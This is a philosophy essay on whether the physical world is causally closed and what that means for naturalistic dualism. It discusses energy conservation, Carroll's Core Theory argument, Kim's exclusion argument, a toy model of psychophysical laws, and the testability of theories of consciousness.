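Many philosophers argue for closure more directly, from the conservation of energy. They say that if a non-physical mind moved anything in the brain, it would change the amount of energy there, violating conservation. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* describes this as a common way of arguing that physics logically entails closure. If the argument worked, it would establish closure without relying on what physiologists have failed to find.

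Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, agree that if a non-physical mind acted on a brain, energy would not be conserved there. They argue that this is a weak objection to dualism because conservation is local and conditional.

Energy conservation is local because it holds separately for each region of space, though cosmologists doubt that the total energy of the universe is well defined. The energy in a region changes only by the amount that flows across its boundary. A brain constantly takes in and gives off energy, so energy is conserved there if these flows account for every change in the brain's energy. Conservation could fail in brains and still hold elsewhere, such as in refrigerators and power stations.

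Conservation is conditional because of a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918. Together with its converse, it implies that energy is conserved if and only if the laws governing a system stay the same over time. A mind that acted on a brain at some moments and not at others would break this condition. Cucu and Pitts illustrate the point with a simple field φ, a quantity with a value at each time t and each place x along a line. It obeys the equation

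∂²φ/∂t² = ∂²φ/∂x² − kφ,

where k is normally a constant but may here vary with time and place, to represent the influence of a mind. If ρ is the density of the field's energy and j is the flow of energy, it follows that

∂ρ/∂t + ∂j/∂x = ½φ² ∂k/∂t.

The left-hand side is the rate at which energy appears at a point without having flowed in from elsewhere. This rate is zero wherever k is constant over time, so energy is conserved there. If a mind changes k, energy appears or disappears, but only where and while k is changing.

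The calculation counts against Lowe's suggestion that a mind could alter physical constants in the brain, such as the charge on the electron, and so influence the brain without creating energy. Cucu and Pitts also reject the idea that a mind might move energy from one place to another, since the local conservation law would then fail at both places. Giving the soul an energy of its own doesn't help either, unless someone can say, for example, what rate of change in a belief would balance the motion of one gram at two metres per second.

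In their view, dualists should accept that energy is not conserved where minds act on brains. In *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019), Pitts likewise asks whether non-conservation is an objection to interactionism or only a consequence that its defenders can accept. Anyone who insists that energy is conserved in brains already assumes that no nonphysical mind acts on them.

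A critic could reply that it is reasonable to extend a law beyond the places where physicists have tested it. Cucu and Pitts agree that it would be unreasonable to suppose, for no reason, that conservation fails on Venus, but they think interactionists have reasons to make an exception for the brain. Chalmers's argument against physicalism gives no such reason, because it works just as well if experiences have no effects. A dualist who relies only on that argument should therefore still expect energy to be conserved in brains.

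Papineau's claim that mental forces could conserve energy is compatible with what Cucu and Pitts say. The forces he has in mind would follow a fixed law and store energy as gravity does, and a mind described by such a law would be much like another field of physics. Whether or not mental influences would conserve energy, we cannot tell from conservation whether they exist. Cucu and Pitts conclude that a good objection to interactionism has to come from studying the brain. They doubt that measuring energy is the best way to do this, and they quote the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield, who points out that the gains or losses might be too small to detect. Cucu thinks that research on voluntary action probably reveals a gap in the chain of physical causes. Few scientists would agree, if Papineau is right that the overwhelming majority accept closure.

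### Carroll's argument from known physics

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll defends closure by appealing to the "Core Theory" rather than to any single conservation law. The Core Theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. On this theory, people consist of electrons, protons and neutrons, which interact through gravity, electromagnetism and the nuclear forces. The theory leaves out dark matter and the Big Bang. Carroll claims only that it is accurate wherever gravity is weak and particles exchange less than about 10¹¹ electronvolts of energy when they interact.

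Brains fall well within these limits, since the electrochemical reactions in living things involve less than 100 electronvolts, about a billion times below the energies at which experiments have confirmed the theory. Undiscovered particles and forces may exist, but Carroll argues that experiments would already have detected any that affect ordinary matter strongly enough to influence behaviour. The theory gives an equation for how any brain state evolves and a rule for the probabilities of measurement outcomes, so Carroll is in effect defending the view that the theory fixes the chances of everything in ordinary human life.

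Most of the precise tests involve collisions between a few particles at a time, whereas a brain contains about 10²⁷. Carroll concedes that the existing data do not exclude laws that take effect only in complex systems. He thinks such laws are very unlikely because the Core Theory is local, meaning that a field at one point responds only to the fields at that same point. An electron therefore obeys the same equations in a brain as in a rock. The particles in a brain are also sparse by physicists' standards, with less than one for every 100,000 cubes whose sides are as long as the electron's Compton wavelength, a standard length in particle physics. These are good reasons to apply the theory to brains, but doing so still extrapolates from evidence gathered elsewhere.

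Carroll then argues that anyone who adds something mental to the basic constituents of the world must either change the Core Theory or accept that the addition does not influence physical behaviour.

Carroll describes two ways to change the theory. Mental states might alter the probabilities of quantum outcomes in the brain, or they might alter the masses and charges of particles there. The second is much like Lowe's proposal and faces the same problem with conservation. Carroll does not say that either change is impossible, but he wants to see the equations and an account of what happens to energy and momentum. Simply giving particles extra mental states would not work either. If electrons could be "happy" or "sad", for instance, they would scatter off one another at different rates from those that physicists measure.

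The other option is what Carroll calls "passive mentalism". Suppose that a given physical state always produces the same mental state, which then produces some behaviour. We could then predict the behaviour from the physical state alone. Carroll concludes that such mental ingredients explain nothing about what people do and are not what we ordinarily mean by consciousness.

Naturalistic dualists take this second option. Carroll's argument therefore supports Chalmers's fourth premise, causal closure, even though Carroll uses it against the position Chalmers bases on that premise. Chalmers accepts the point about explanation, so he would dispute only what Carroll infers from it.

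### Replies to Carroll

Carroll was responding to a book by the philosopher Philip Goff, a panpsychist, who holds that consciousness is present in the basic constituents of matter. Goff's reply, in *Putting Consciousness First*, relies on Russellian monism. He thinks properties such as charge are forms of consciousness, so when charge moves a particle, consciousness moves it. On this view, consciousness can affect everything without any change to the equations. Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, defends a related view on which the cosmos as a whole has mental properties that explain its lawful order. He argues that this view neither changes the known laws nor violates closure.

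Carroll, in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, compares Goff's view with explaining why a coffee cup stays on a table. If the table is iron, the iron plays a role in holding up the cup. But a wooden table would hold it up just as well, so the iron does not explain why the cup does not fall. He makes the same point about software, which can run on different kinds of hardware. Goff (2021), in *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll*, answers that a program's ability to run on other machines does not mean that the machine running it does nothing.

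Both seem to be right, because Carroll is talking about what explains behaviour and Goff about what produces it. Chalmers drew the same distinction in 1996. So the second half of Carroll's dilemma should be weaker. Non-physicalists who don't propose changes to physics must accept that behaviour can be explained without mentioning consciousness, but they need not accept that consciousness causes nothing.

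Goff also considers strong emergence, the idea that a complex whole such as a brain has causal powers that nobody could predict from its parts. He says that such powers would add to the Core Theory without changing it, because the theory describes only the powers that particles and fields have in themselves. Carroll replies that a local theory leaves no room for such additions. Goff grants that the Core Theory alone would wrongly predict the positions of some particles in a brain with such powers. If these powers belonged to consciousness, closure would be false in the sense that Chalmers needs, whether or not they counted as a change to the Core Theory.

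Whether there are such powers is an empirical question. In his early work Goff accepted Papineau's argument that researchers would probably have found them by now, but conversations with neuroscientists later made him doubt it. He says neuroscientists understand the basic chemistry of neurons and a fair amount about the brain's large-scale functions, but very little about how cells carry out those functions. A single pixel of a functional MRI scan, for example, covers about 5.5 million neurons.

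This weakens the evidence from physiology but not Carroll's argument, which does not depend on knowing how the brain performs its functions. To reject closure, one has to suppose both that the laws governing particles everywhere else fail in brains and that neuroscientists have so far missed the effects. This could be true, but there is no positive evidence for it. Koksvik (2006), in *In Defence of Interactionism*, argues that we lack credible evidence for closure and that the arguments for it rely on a premise dualists have no reason to accept. That seems too strong. Closure is an empirical generalisation with good support, though it is not a law of physics and does not follow from one. Nobody has tested it directly in a living brain with anything like the precision of particle physics.

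### Chalmers's second thoughts

Chalmers accepted closure in 1996 and set interactionism aside partly because it seemed incompatible with physics. In 2002 he wrote that he had been "as guilty of this as anyone" and now found the argument from physics "much too glib". He noted that experiments had neither revealed nor ruled out effects of experience on the physical world. He also thought that quantum mechanics might leave room for such effects, and that physicists could reasonably add a mental force to the four they recognise. Carroll's argument makes the extra force less plausible, because experiments should already have detected any ordinary force strong enough to matter in the brain.

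Even in 2002, Chalmers was "not especially inclined" to endorse interactionism. He still saw some merit in other reasons he had given against it in 1996. One was that consciousness could make an interesting difference to behaviour only by acting non-randomly, which would violate the probabilities that quantum mechanics assigns. An interactionist could deny that those probabilities hold in brains, or settle for a random causal role. Another reason was that denying closure gains little, since Russellian monism gives experience a causal role without denying it. But by 2002 Chalmers thought that interactionism had one significant advantage over Russellian monism, which is that it doesn't have to explain how the experiences, or ingredients of experience, in countless particles combine into the single experience of a person hearing middle C.

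## In what sense physics and consciousness are independent

To conclude that experience is irrelevant to behaviour, Chalmers needs both causal closure and his claim that experience does not supervene logically on the physical. Closure alone is not enough, because a reductive physicalist can accept it and still hold that pain makes people pull their hands away from hot pans. On her view, pain is one of the physical causes.

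### Explanatory irrelevance

Suppose a cook touches a hot pan, pulls her hand away and says "That hurts." If closure is true, her movements have a complete physical explanation, and if experience does not supervene logically on the physical, that explanation does not imply that she felt anything. Chalmers calls this explanatory irrelevance.

The zombie thought experiment leads to the same result. The cook's zombie twin makes the same movements for the same physical reasons, and experience plays no part in explaining what the twin does. Every physical event in the twin's world also happens in ours, so the same explanation works for the cook. Chalmers notes that similar reasoning led Robert Kirk and William Seager to doubt their own arguments against physicalism. He accepts the reasoning as far as it concerns explanation.

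We can still reasonably say that the cook pulled her hand away because it hurt. If laws of nature tie pain to a certain brain state, and that state makes her arm move, then pain reliably precedes the movement. Chalmers accepts that experience is relevant in this indirect way, but he thinks a more basic explanation leaves it out. "Pain" can also mean the functional state that injury produces and that leads to withdrawal, and pain in that sense is part of the basic explanation.

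Chalmers argues that non-reductive physicalists and Russellian monists have to accept explanatory irrelevance too. They may be able to say that experience causes behaviour, but they usually grant that zombies are conceivable, and so that the physical explanation of the cook's behaviour does not imply any experience. A physicalist who identifies pain with a brain state could answer that an explanation citing the brain state also cites the pain, whether or not anyone can deduce this. That answer is fair if the identity holds. Explanatory irrelevance is weaker than it sounds, because it is a claim about what one can deduce from an explanation.

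### Why temperature and memory are different

This argument might rule out too much. A physicist could explain why a sealed can exploded in a fire by tracking every molecule, without mentioning temperature. A neuroscientist could explain how someone found her way home without mentioning memory. If a complete lower-level explanation made everything else irrelevant, temperature and memory would be as irrelevant as experience. Jaegwon Kim called this the problem of explanatory exclusion.

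Chalmers replies that the lower-level explanations in these cases imply the higher-level facts. A full description of the molecules in the can implies the temperature of the gas. A full description of how the person's brain stored the route and later used it is a description of memory. He compares this to explaining that a man wants female company because he is male and unmarried. It would be absurd to conclude from this explanation that his being a bachelor is irrelevant.

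The higher-level explanation is often better because it omits details that make no difference. The can would have exploded wherever the individual molecules had been, as long as the gas was that hot.

In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers makes a similar point about heat. Heat makes metal expand, starts fires and passes from one thing to another, and any world physically identical to ours would contain something that does all this. The molecular theory leaves out only the experience of feeling heat, which does not follow from the physics.

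### A model with three laws

A small model makes the independence of physics from experience easier to see. Let P(t) be the physical state of the cook's brain at time t. The physics is a rule F that takes each physical state to the next:

P(t+1) = F(P(t)).

A psychophysical law g assigns an experience Q(t) to each physical state:

Q(t) = g(P(t)).

Suppose that the cook's brain has only three states. In Contact, signals from her hand are on their way to the cortex. In Burn, the cortex registers the injury. In Response, the motor cortex makes her pull her hand away and say "That hurts." F takes Contact to Burn and Burn to Response. Here are three candidates for g:

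| Brain state | Pain law | Pleasure law | Blank law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact | Pressure | Pressure | Nothing |
| Burn | Pain | Pleasure | Nothing |
| Response | Relief | Relief | Nothing |

Under all three laws, the physical history is Contact, Burn, Response, and the cook says "That hurts." This is because g does not appear in the rule for P(t+1). Given the starting state P(0), we can calculate P(1) = F(P(0)), then P(2) = F(P(1)), and so on, without knowing which law is true.

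An outside observer might record the cook's words or scan her brain. Whatever evidence E he collects depends only on the physical history, so

Pr(E | pain law) = Pr(E | pleasure law) = Pr(E | blank law).

By Bayes's theorem, evidence changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only if it is more probable on one than on the other. An observer who starts out 90% confident in the pain law and 5% confident in each of the other two should have the same confidence after watching a million burns, because what he observes is equally probable under all three. This would still be true if physics involved chance, since F would then assign the same probabilities to the possible next states whichever law was true.

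Under the general definition in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019), a model of consciousness describes the physical as closed if and only if it allows exactly the same physical histories as the physical theory it builds on. The pain, pleasure and blank laws all meet this condition.

The model assumes both of Chalmers's premises. A reductive physicalist would say that the pleasure and blank laws make no sense, because being in Burn just is being in pain. An interactionist would reject the rule for P(t+1) because it leaves out Q. The cook seems to have evidence that the observer lacks, since she feels the burn, but she would say the same words under any of the laws. That raises a separate question about how she knows what she feels.

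### Are physics and consciousness orthogonal?

Whether physics and consciousness are orthogonal in this model, like the two axes of a graph, depends on what kind of independence one means.

Physics and consciousness are conceptually independent in the sense that a complete physical description does not settle, by reasoning alone, what anyone experiences. In other words, consciousness does not logically supervene on the physical. The pleasure law resembles the inverted spectrum but is more extreme. In that thought experiment, someone physically identical to you has blue experiences where you have red ones, but also calls them "red". Critics such as C. L. Hardin object that human colour experience is too asymmetrical for such a swap. Red seems warm and blue cool, and we seem to distinguish more shades of red than of yellow. If red and yellow experiences changed places, a person might be able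 to sort more shades of yellow than she could experience.

Chalmers answers that such a mismatch is odd but not contradictory. He adds that one can imagine simpler creatures who see just two colours, with no such asymmetry between them. This example may show that colours could be inverted, but it does not help the pleasure law, because hardly any two experiences seem less interchangeable than pain and pleasure. Anyone who thinks that pain by its nature involves wanting it to stop will doubt that the pleasure law is coherent, but this objection does not apply to the blank law.

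Physics is also dynamically independent of experience. *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (2023) defines consciousness as dynamically relevant, according to a given theory, if it makes a difference to how physical states evolve over time. In the model it makes no difference, since one can replace the law g without changing any P(t). But experience does depend on physics, since changing the brain state usually changes the experience. The comparison with two axes is misleading here, because the axes of a graph are independent of each other.

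*Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) argues that causal closure cannot be defined on the interventionist account of causation. On that account, roughly, a cause is something that one could manipulate to change its effect, and the paper argues that the language of physics contains no such asymmetry between cause and effect. If this is right, it is a problem for definitions of closure that use the word "cause", but not for dynamical independence, which requires only that the rule for the next physical state not include experience.

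Physics and experience are not statistically independent, however. Two things are statistically independent if learning about one never changes the probability of the other. Suppose the pain law is true, the cook's brain is in Burn 1% of the time, and she is never in pain otherwise. The probability that she is in pain at a random moment is then 1%, but it is 100% given that her brain is in Burn. As Gertler explains, naturalistic dualists think that experience could vary independently of the physical, but generally accept that it will not, because of the laws of nature.

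Chalmers therefore thinks that the claim "the cook would have pulled her hand away even if she had felt no pain" is false on the most natural reading. If we hold the laws of nature fixed, she could have felt no pain only if her brain had been in a different state, and then she would have behaved differently. The claim is true only if we imagine different psychophysical laws. He does not think this makes pain a cause, because two things can be correlated without either causing the other, as the hair colours of identical twins are. But such regularities help to explain why people assume that pain is a cause.

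Some writers describe the view in stronger terms than Chalmers did. Macías (2024), in *Freedom under naturalistic dualism*, presents it as combining physicalism about how matter behaves, the immediate reality of subjective experience, and epiphenomenalism. On this reading, matter evolves by its own laws and determines experience, but experience has no effect on matter. Macías argues that this poses no problem for free will. When a person considers the possible futures that depend on her actions, she forms an idea of what she is free to do, and this idea is real as part of her experience even if physics determines what she will choose.

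Macías replaces zombies with Laplace's demon, an imagined intelligence that knows the state of every particle and all the laws of physics. The demon could predict everything the cook will do but could not tell whether she is conscious. In the model's terms, it knows F and every P(t), but not g.

*The mind-brain relationship and the perspective of meaning* (2024) likewise takes naturalistic dualism to deny that consciousness has any causal power in the physical world. Both readings go further than the 1996 book. Chalmers claimed dynamical independence when he wrote that psychophysical laws "will not interfere with physical laws", but he did not infer that experience causes nothing. The model is compatible with either position, because its equations describe how one state depends on another but do not specify whether that dependence is causal.

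### What scientists can measure

If experience makes no difference to the physical history, physicists and neuroscientists can continue their work unchanged. Paul Churchland argued that dualism is inconsistent with evolutionary biology and with modern physics and chemistry. Chalmers replies that his version accepts everything these sciences have established about the physical world. If the psychophysical laws have always held, experience appeared as soon as there were physical systems of the right kind, and its evolution required no special event.

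The drawback is that progress in neuroscience supports neither side. Naturalistic dualists and physicalists both expect neuroscience to explain completely how the cook's brain produces her movements.

No instrument could detect experience directly. Chalmers says that we lack an "experience meter", so researchers have to rely on indirect signs such as subjects' reports. His example is the neural oscillations that Crick and Koch linked to consciousness. The evidence for the link is that the oscillations seem to accompany information that a subject can report and act on. If they turned out to have no special connection with report or the control of behaviour, nobody would have a reason to associate them with experience.

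On his account, scientists doing this kind of research must first assume the principle that experience goes with awareness, his term for information being directly available for report and for the deliberate control of behaviour. Experiments can then show which brain processes make information available in this way, and researchers infer that these processes go with experience. No experiment could overturn the principle. To find experience without awareness, for instance, a researcher would need some sign of experience other than the subject's ability to report it or act on it.

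Chalmers argues in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that external observation can reveal only structure and function, because it works through physical processes such as light and sound. If a table had some further property that did not affect those processes, we could never detect it and would have no reason to believe in it. Experience is the exception because each of us has access to our own.

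### Other minds

On this view, it is a real question how anyone knows that other people are conscious. Chalmers remarks that there is no problem of "other lives" or "other heights". A full physical description of the cook settles whether she is alive and how tall she is but, on his view, not whether she is in pain.

He answers the question with an inference to the best explanation. Suppose the observer burns his own hand and it hurts. He now knows that the pleasure and blank laws are false in his own case, which he could not have learned by watching the cook. He can then infer that the cook probably feels pain too. It is possible that the pain law holds only for the observer and that the cook feels pleasure or nothing, but a law of nature with an exception for everyone else is more complicated than one without, and he has no reason to believe in the exception.

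Chalmers gives several examples of such arbitrary laws. Perhaps awareness gives rise to consciousness only in Australians, or only within a hundred million miles of a star, or only in Chalmers himself. All of these fit the evidence from his own life. He compares them to a version of Newton's laws in which every action has an equal and opposite reaction unless the objects are made of gold.

The argument needs both the observer's own experience and an appeal to simplicity. Simplicity alone would not favour the pain law over the pleasure law, since the two are equally simple. It would favour the blank law, which is equivalent to no psychophysical law at all. Chalmers accepts something close to this when he says that someone who knew only the physical facts might most naturally conclude that nobody has experiences and that people merely talk as if they did. The observer's own pain rules out that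 conclusion, and he can then appeal to simplicity to extend what he has learned to the cook.

An obvious objection is that this generalises from a single person. The observer has noticed thousands of regularities, but they all concern one brain, and he has probably never seen what that brain was doing at the time. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because a physicist who adopts the simplest law that fits her data can test it on new cases, whereas the observer can never check whether the pain law holds for the cook.

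For these reasons, our evidence for the cook's pain is less direct than our evidence for her height, though it would be strange to doubt her pain because of them. Non-reductive physicalists share this difficulty with dualists. They think that the physical facts necessitate her pain but do not allow us to deduce it, so they have to rely on some similar inference. Functionalists who think that being in pain just means having a state with a certain role can avoid the problem, at least in principle.

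### Does closure make theories of consciousness untestable?

In *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, Kleiner and Hartmann (2021) use the lack of decisive evidence to argue against closure. They claim that no experiment can distinguish between two theories of consciousness that both respect closure, and that an assumption with this consequence is unscientific.

Their argument starts from the fact that scientists must store or transmit a result before they can analyse it. A hard disk stores data as a pattern of magnetisation, so two disks cannot hold different data without differing physically. The same is true of ink on paper and of sound waves. It also applies to introspection, because a subject must speak, write or press a button to tell other scientists what she has noticed.

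The proof is short. Let N be the physical events that natural science explains, predicts or otherwise determines, now or in the future. Let E₁ and E₂ be the physical events that two theories of consciousness include. If both theories respect closure, neither changes the scientific account of any physical event, so everything in E₁ and E₂ has a counterpart in N. Both theories must also include the events in the storage device, or the experiment could not take place. If d is the function that takes physical events to the data on the device, then

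d(E₁) = d(N) = d(E₂).

The two theories therefore allow exactly the same results in every experiment.

The model with three laws is a simple instance of this result. Kleiner and Hartmann apply the result to dualism, to functionalist and identity theories generally, and to leading scientific theories such as global neuronal workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. They also apply it to illusionist theories, whose supporters want to explain only why people believe they are conscious.

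The argument does not apply to theories of temperature. In statistical physics, the probabilities of a gas's microphysical states depend on its temperature, so a physicist who changed the theory of how temperature depends on molecules would also have to change these probabilities. Rival theories of temperature therefore have different implications for the molecules, and physicists can in principle distinguish them by experiment. This is close to Chalmers's reason for thinking that temperature is not explanatorily irrelevant.

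Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that either experimenters are tacitly assuming that consciousness changes physical events, and should say so, or their experiments do not support their conclusions. Either way, Kleiner and Hartmann recommend giving up closure, and they want theories of consciousness to explain how consciousness comes to determine reports.

The result seems less damaging to actual experiments than this suggests. Researchers do not know N in advance. Supporters of two theories may disagree about which brain processes occur when people report seeing a face, and an experiment can show that one side is wrong. Kleiner and Hartmann accept that experiments can reveal errors in what a theory implies about physical events. But no experiment can, on its own, test a theory's further claim about which physical events come with experience.

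In practice, researchers assume that people's reports of their experiences are mostly accurate. With this assumption, the data do favour the pain law, because the cook says "That hurts" just after her brain has been in Burn, and her report would be false under the pleasure and blank laws. But this result depends heavily on the assumption, which nobody can test by experiment if closure is true.

Chalmers had already discussed the worry about untestability in 1996. He proposed that a theory of consciousness should fit each person's own experience, be as simple as possible, and be consistent with some plausible assumptions, such as that reports and memories of experience are mostly accurate. He pointed out that every science relies on judgments of plausibility. No observation rules out the theory that the world began fifty years ago with its fossils and memories in place, but nobody takes it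 seriously. In his view, untestability would become a serious problem only if two equally simple theories met all these conditions, and at the time none did.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that closure would make all theories of consciousness equally credible. Still, consciousness researchers depend on such judgments more than geologists do. A geologist needs them to dismiss contrived alternatives to theories she can test in many other ways, whereas a consciousness researcher needs them to reach any conclusion about another person's experience. Chalmers conceded that the evidence for theories of consciousness will probably never be as strong as it is elsewhere in science.

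Mckilliam adds in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that our limited access to consciousness makes measurements hard to improve. Scientists in other fields often start with a crude measure, use it to develop a theory, and then use the theory to build a better measure, as physicists did with thermometers. This is harder for consciousness if nobody can tell when a new measure has corrected the mistakes of an old one.

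*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) presents a related dilemma about testing. An experimenter infers what a subject is experiencing from her reports or behaviour, and compares this with what a theory predicts from the state of her brain. If the inference and the prediction are independent, one could imagine replacing the subject with a system that gives the same reports but works differently inside, so that the theory's prediction changes but the experimenter's inference does not. At least one of the two predictions would then be wrong. If the theory's supporters instead base their predictions on the reports, as behaviourists do, prediction and inference can never conflict and the test is worthless.

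One proposed way out, mentioned in *Falsification and consciousness*, is to consider only theories that do not describe the physical as closed. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, defends functionalist theories against the substitution argument. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) considers the possibility that no evidence could decide between theories of consciousness, but finds more promise in theories on which prediction and inference depend on each other loosely enough that they can disagree.

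Part of the difficulty would remain even if we gave up closure. Suppose that experience does affect the brain, so that P(t+1) = F(P(t), Q(t)), and that pain takes the cook from Burn to Response. A rival theorist can swap pain and pleasure in both the psychophysical law and F. On his theory, Burn produces pleasure, and pleasure makes the cook pull her hand away and say "That hurts." The physical history is the same. An experiment might show that the known laws of physics fail in her brain, which would be important evidence for interactionism. But to show that pain was responsible rather than pleasure, researchers would still have to assume that her report was accurate.

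## Whether causal closure rules out a non-physical component

Causal closure is the claim that physical causes are enough to produce every physical event. It restricts only what causes physical events, so it is compatible with a non-physical pain that has no effects. An argument from closure to physicalism therefore needs a further premise, and critics of dualism have proposed several. Not every physicalist is persuaded by the resulting arguments. Lycan, who had been a materialist for forty years when he wrote *Giving Dualism its Due*, argues there that nobody has made a convincing case even against immaterial souls.

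### The exclusion argument

The best-known further premise is that events do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes. Jaegwon Kim based the exclusion argument on it, developing an idea from a 1968 paper by Norman Malcolm. Take the cook who touches a hot pan and pulls her hand away. The argument concerns four claims:

1. Distinctness: her pain is not a physical state.
2. Efficacy: her pain is enough, in the circumstances, to make her hand move.
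3. Closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. No double causing: the effects of experiences do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a man's death does when two members of a firing squad hit him at once.

By Efficacy, the pain makes her hand move. By Closure, the movement also has a sufficient physical cause, presumably Burn, the brain state in which her cortex registers the injury. By Distinctness, the pain and Burn are different things, so the movement has two sufficient causes. By the same reasoning, every action someone takes because of an experience has two sufficient causes, which contradicts No double causing.

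Any three of the claims are consistent, so the conflict does not by itself tell us which one is false.

| Claim dropped | Resulting position |
| --- | --- |
| Distinctness | Reductive physicalism: the pain is a physical state, such as Burn |
| Efficacy | Epiphenomenalism: the pain has no physical effects |
| Closure | Interactionism: the movement would lack a sufficient cause without the pain |
| No double causing | Overdetermination: the pain and Burn are each enough |

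The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* also lists compatibilists, who think an effect can have two sufficient causes without being overdetermined the way a firing-squad death is. Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, defends this view on behalf of non-reductive physicalists. She thinks two causes do not compete if they are closely enough related, as she thinks a pain and its physical basis are.

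One could shorten the argument by assuming that physical events have only physical causes. Efficacy and Distinctness would together contradict that assumption, so the argument would not need to mention double causing. Bennett rightly considers this a bad starting point because it assumes that the pain and Burn cannot both be causes, which is the point in dispute.

In 1996 Chalmers accepted Distinctness and Closure but did not decide between Efficacy and No double causing. He also hoped that experience might belong to the inner nature of physical causes, in which case the pain and Burn would not be competing causes. The exclusion argument supports physicalism only for someone who is more confident of Efficacy and No double causing than of the arguments for Distinctness.

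Most people find Efficacy obvious. Chalmers replied in 2002 that we would believe it just as firmly if experiences had no effects, because we would still see certain actions regularly follow them. Some critics accuse dualists of a double standard for trusting intuition when arguing against physicalism but dismissing it when it favours mental causation. Chalmers answers that denying experience contradicts our first-person evidence, whereas denying its causal role does not. This is a good answer to eliminativists but a weaker one to other physicalists, because the cook can know from first-person evidence that she is in pain, but not that the pain is non-physical. To conclude that, she needs the intuition that zombies are conceivable.

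Kim did not end up a complete physicalist. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he still argued that mental states must be reducible to physical ones to have effects. He thought that beliefs and desires meet this condition but the felt qualities of experience do not. He made an exception for the similarities and differences between those qualities, which show up in behaviour. A driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones needs the two colours to look different, but how each one looks does not matter. So Kim gave up Efficacy for the intrinsic character of experience, which he called the "mental residue", and kept it for nearly everything else.

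A review of Kim's *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out a gap in his argument. Kim argues that one cannot define felt qualities by their causal roles, and concludes that they are not physical. But they might depend on the physical in some looser way that is still enough for physicalism, as non-reductive physicalists believe. Even so, Kim's final position shows how little force the exclusion argument has against someone who finds Distinctness compelling.

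Dropping Efficacy may not solve the problem. *An Exclusion Problem for Epiphenomenalist Dualism* argues that epiphenomenalists face an exclusion problem of their own, arising from symmetries of determination and influence in a wide class of physical theories. If the argument is sound, epiphenomenalism loses its main attraction, that it avoids both overdetermination and violations of closure.

### Must real things have causal powers?

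Another argument from closure to physicalism uses the principle that to be real is to have causal powers. Kim called it Alexander's dictum, after the philosopher Samuel Alexander, who complained that an epiphenomenal mind would have nothing to do in nature. If experience is non-physical and closure prevents it from causing anything, the principle implies that experience does not exist.

The argument also relies on No double causing, because without it experience could have causal powers even if closure is true. It also depends on how one states the principle that links being real to having causal powers. In Plato's *Sophist*, a visitor from Elea proposes that a thing is real if it can affect something else or be affected. Non-physical pain would pass this test because the brain affects it, so the critic has to require that real things produce effects.

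An epiphenomenalist might try to satisfy even this requirement by saying that experiences cause other experiences. Perhaps the cook's pain makes her feel dread a moment later. Kim argued against this too, in what Bennett calls a further twist on the exclusion problem. The dread has its own basis in the brain, which is enough to ensure that she feels it, so the earlier pain again seems to contribute nothing.

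The principle that everything that exists has effects is not obviously true. Many philosophers believe that numbers exist, even though numbers don't cause anything. A physicalist may be content to deny that numbers exist, and Bennett suggests that physicalists should be suspicious of them anyway. But since the principle excludes numbers, it needs to be argued for before anyone can use it to exclude pain.

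The best argument that causal closure rules out a non-physical component is probably that we learn about things through their effects on us. Chalmers accepts this for everything we perceive but makes an exception for our own experiences. Whether he is justified in making this exception depends on how anyone could know about an experience that causes nothing, which is a harder question than whether such an experience could exist.

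### Parsimony

Even if things that have no effects can exist, there might be no good reason to believe in them. In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), Smart's main reason for denying that sensations are irreducibly mental was Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't posit more kinds of thing than we need. He thought science was increasingly showing that organisms are physical and chemical mechanisms, and that consciousness seemed to be the one exception. Closure appears to strengthen his case, because if physical causes account for all behaviour, non-physical experience accounts for none of it.

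Chalmers replies that nobody posited experience to account for behaviour. He contrasts it with UFOs, which people posit to explain strange lights in the sky and markings on the ground. If something else explains the lights and markings, there is no longer any reason to believe in UFOs. But nobody came to believe in pain because it explained why hands move away from hot pans. Pain is one of the things a theory of the mind has to explain, so we can't discard it for failing to explain something else.

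This is a good reply to anyone who wants to eliminate experience, but Smart believed in sensations and thought that they were brain processes. He and Chalmers would agree that the cook is in pain. They disagree about whether her pain is something more than what is happening in her brain, and Smart's answer is simpler. Chalmers grants that simplicity is a good reason to prefer physicalism when other things are equal, but he thinks they are not, because physicalism cannot account for experience. His answer to Occam's razor therefore depends on the arguments against physicalism, and a reader who finds those arguments inconclusive still has a reason to side with Smart.

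In a second, similar argument, Smart called it "frankly unbelievable" that physics should be able to explain everything except sensations. Physical explanation has worked for life and the weather, so we might expect it to work for experience too.

Chalmers distrusts this induction partly because life and the weather raise questions only about structure and function. He also argues that we learn about the outside world through physical signals, and if closure is true, anything that makes a difference to those signals must be physical or follow from the physical facts. People looking outward would therefore find only things that physics can explain, even if something non-physical existed. It's a clever reply that uses closure, usually a premise against dualism, to defend it. It gives no reason to think that experience is an exception, but it does make the successes of physics elsewhere weaker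 evidence about experience than they seem.

### Laws that dangle

Smart also objected to the laws that dualists need. In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, he borrowed Herbert Feigl's phrase "nomological danglers" for sensations connected to the physical world by laws of their own. He thought such laws would be very odd, because the basic laws of physics relate simple things, while a law connecting pain with the brain would have to involve an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons.

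These laws would be odd in two ways. They would be complicated, whereas other basic laws are simple, and they would let the physical world affect experience without letting experience affect the physical world. Chalmers expects psychophysical laws to be simple. He can reply to the complaint about complexity that the laws might connect experience with some general feature of brains, in which case no basic law would need to mention neurons.

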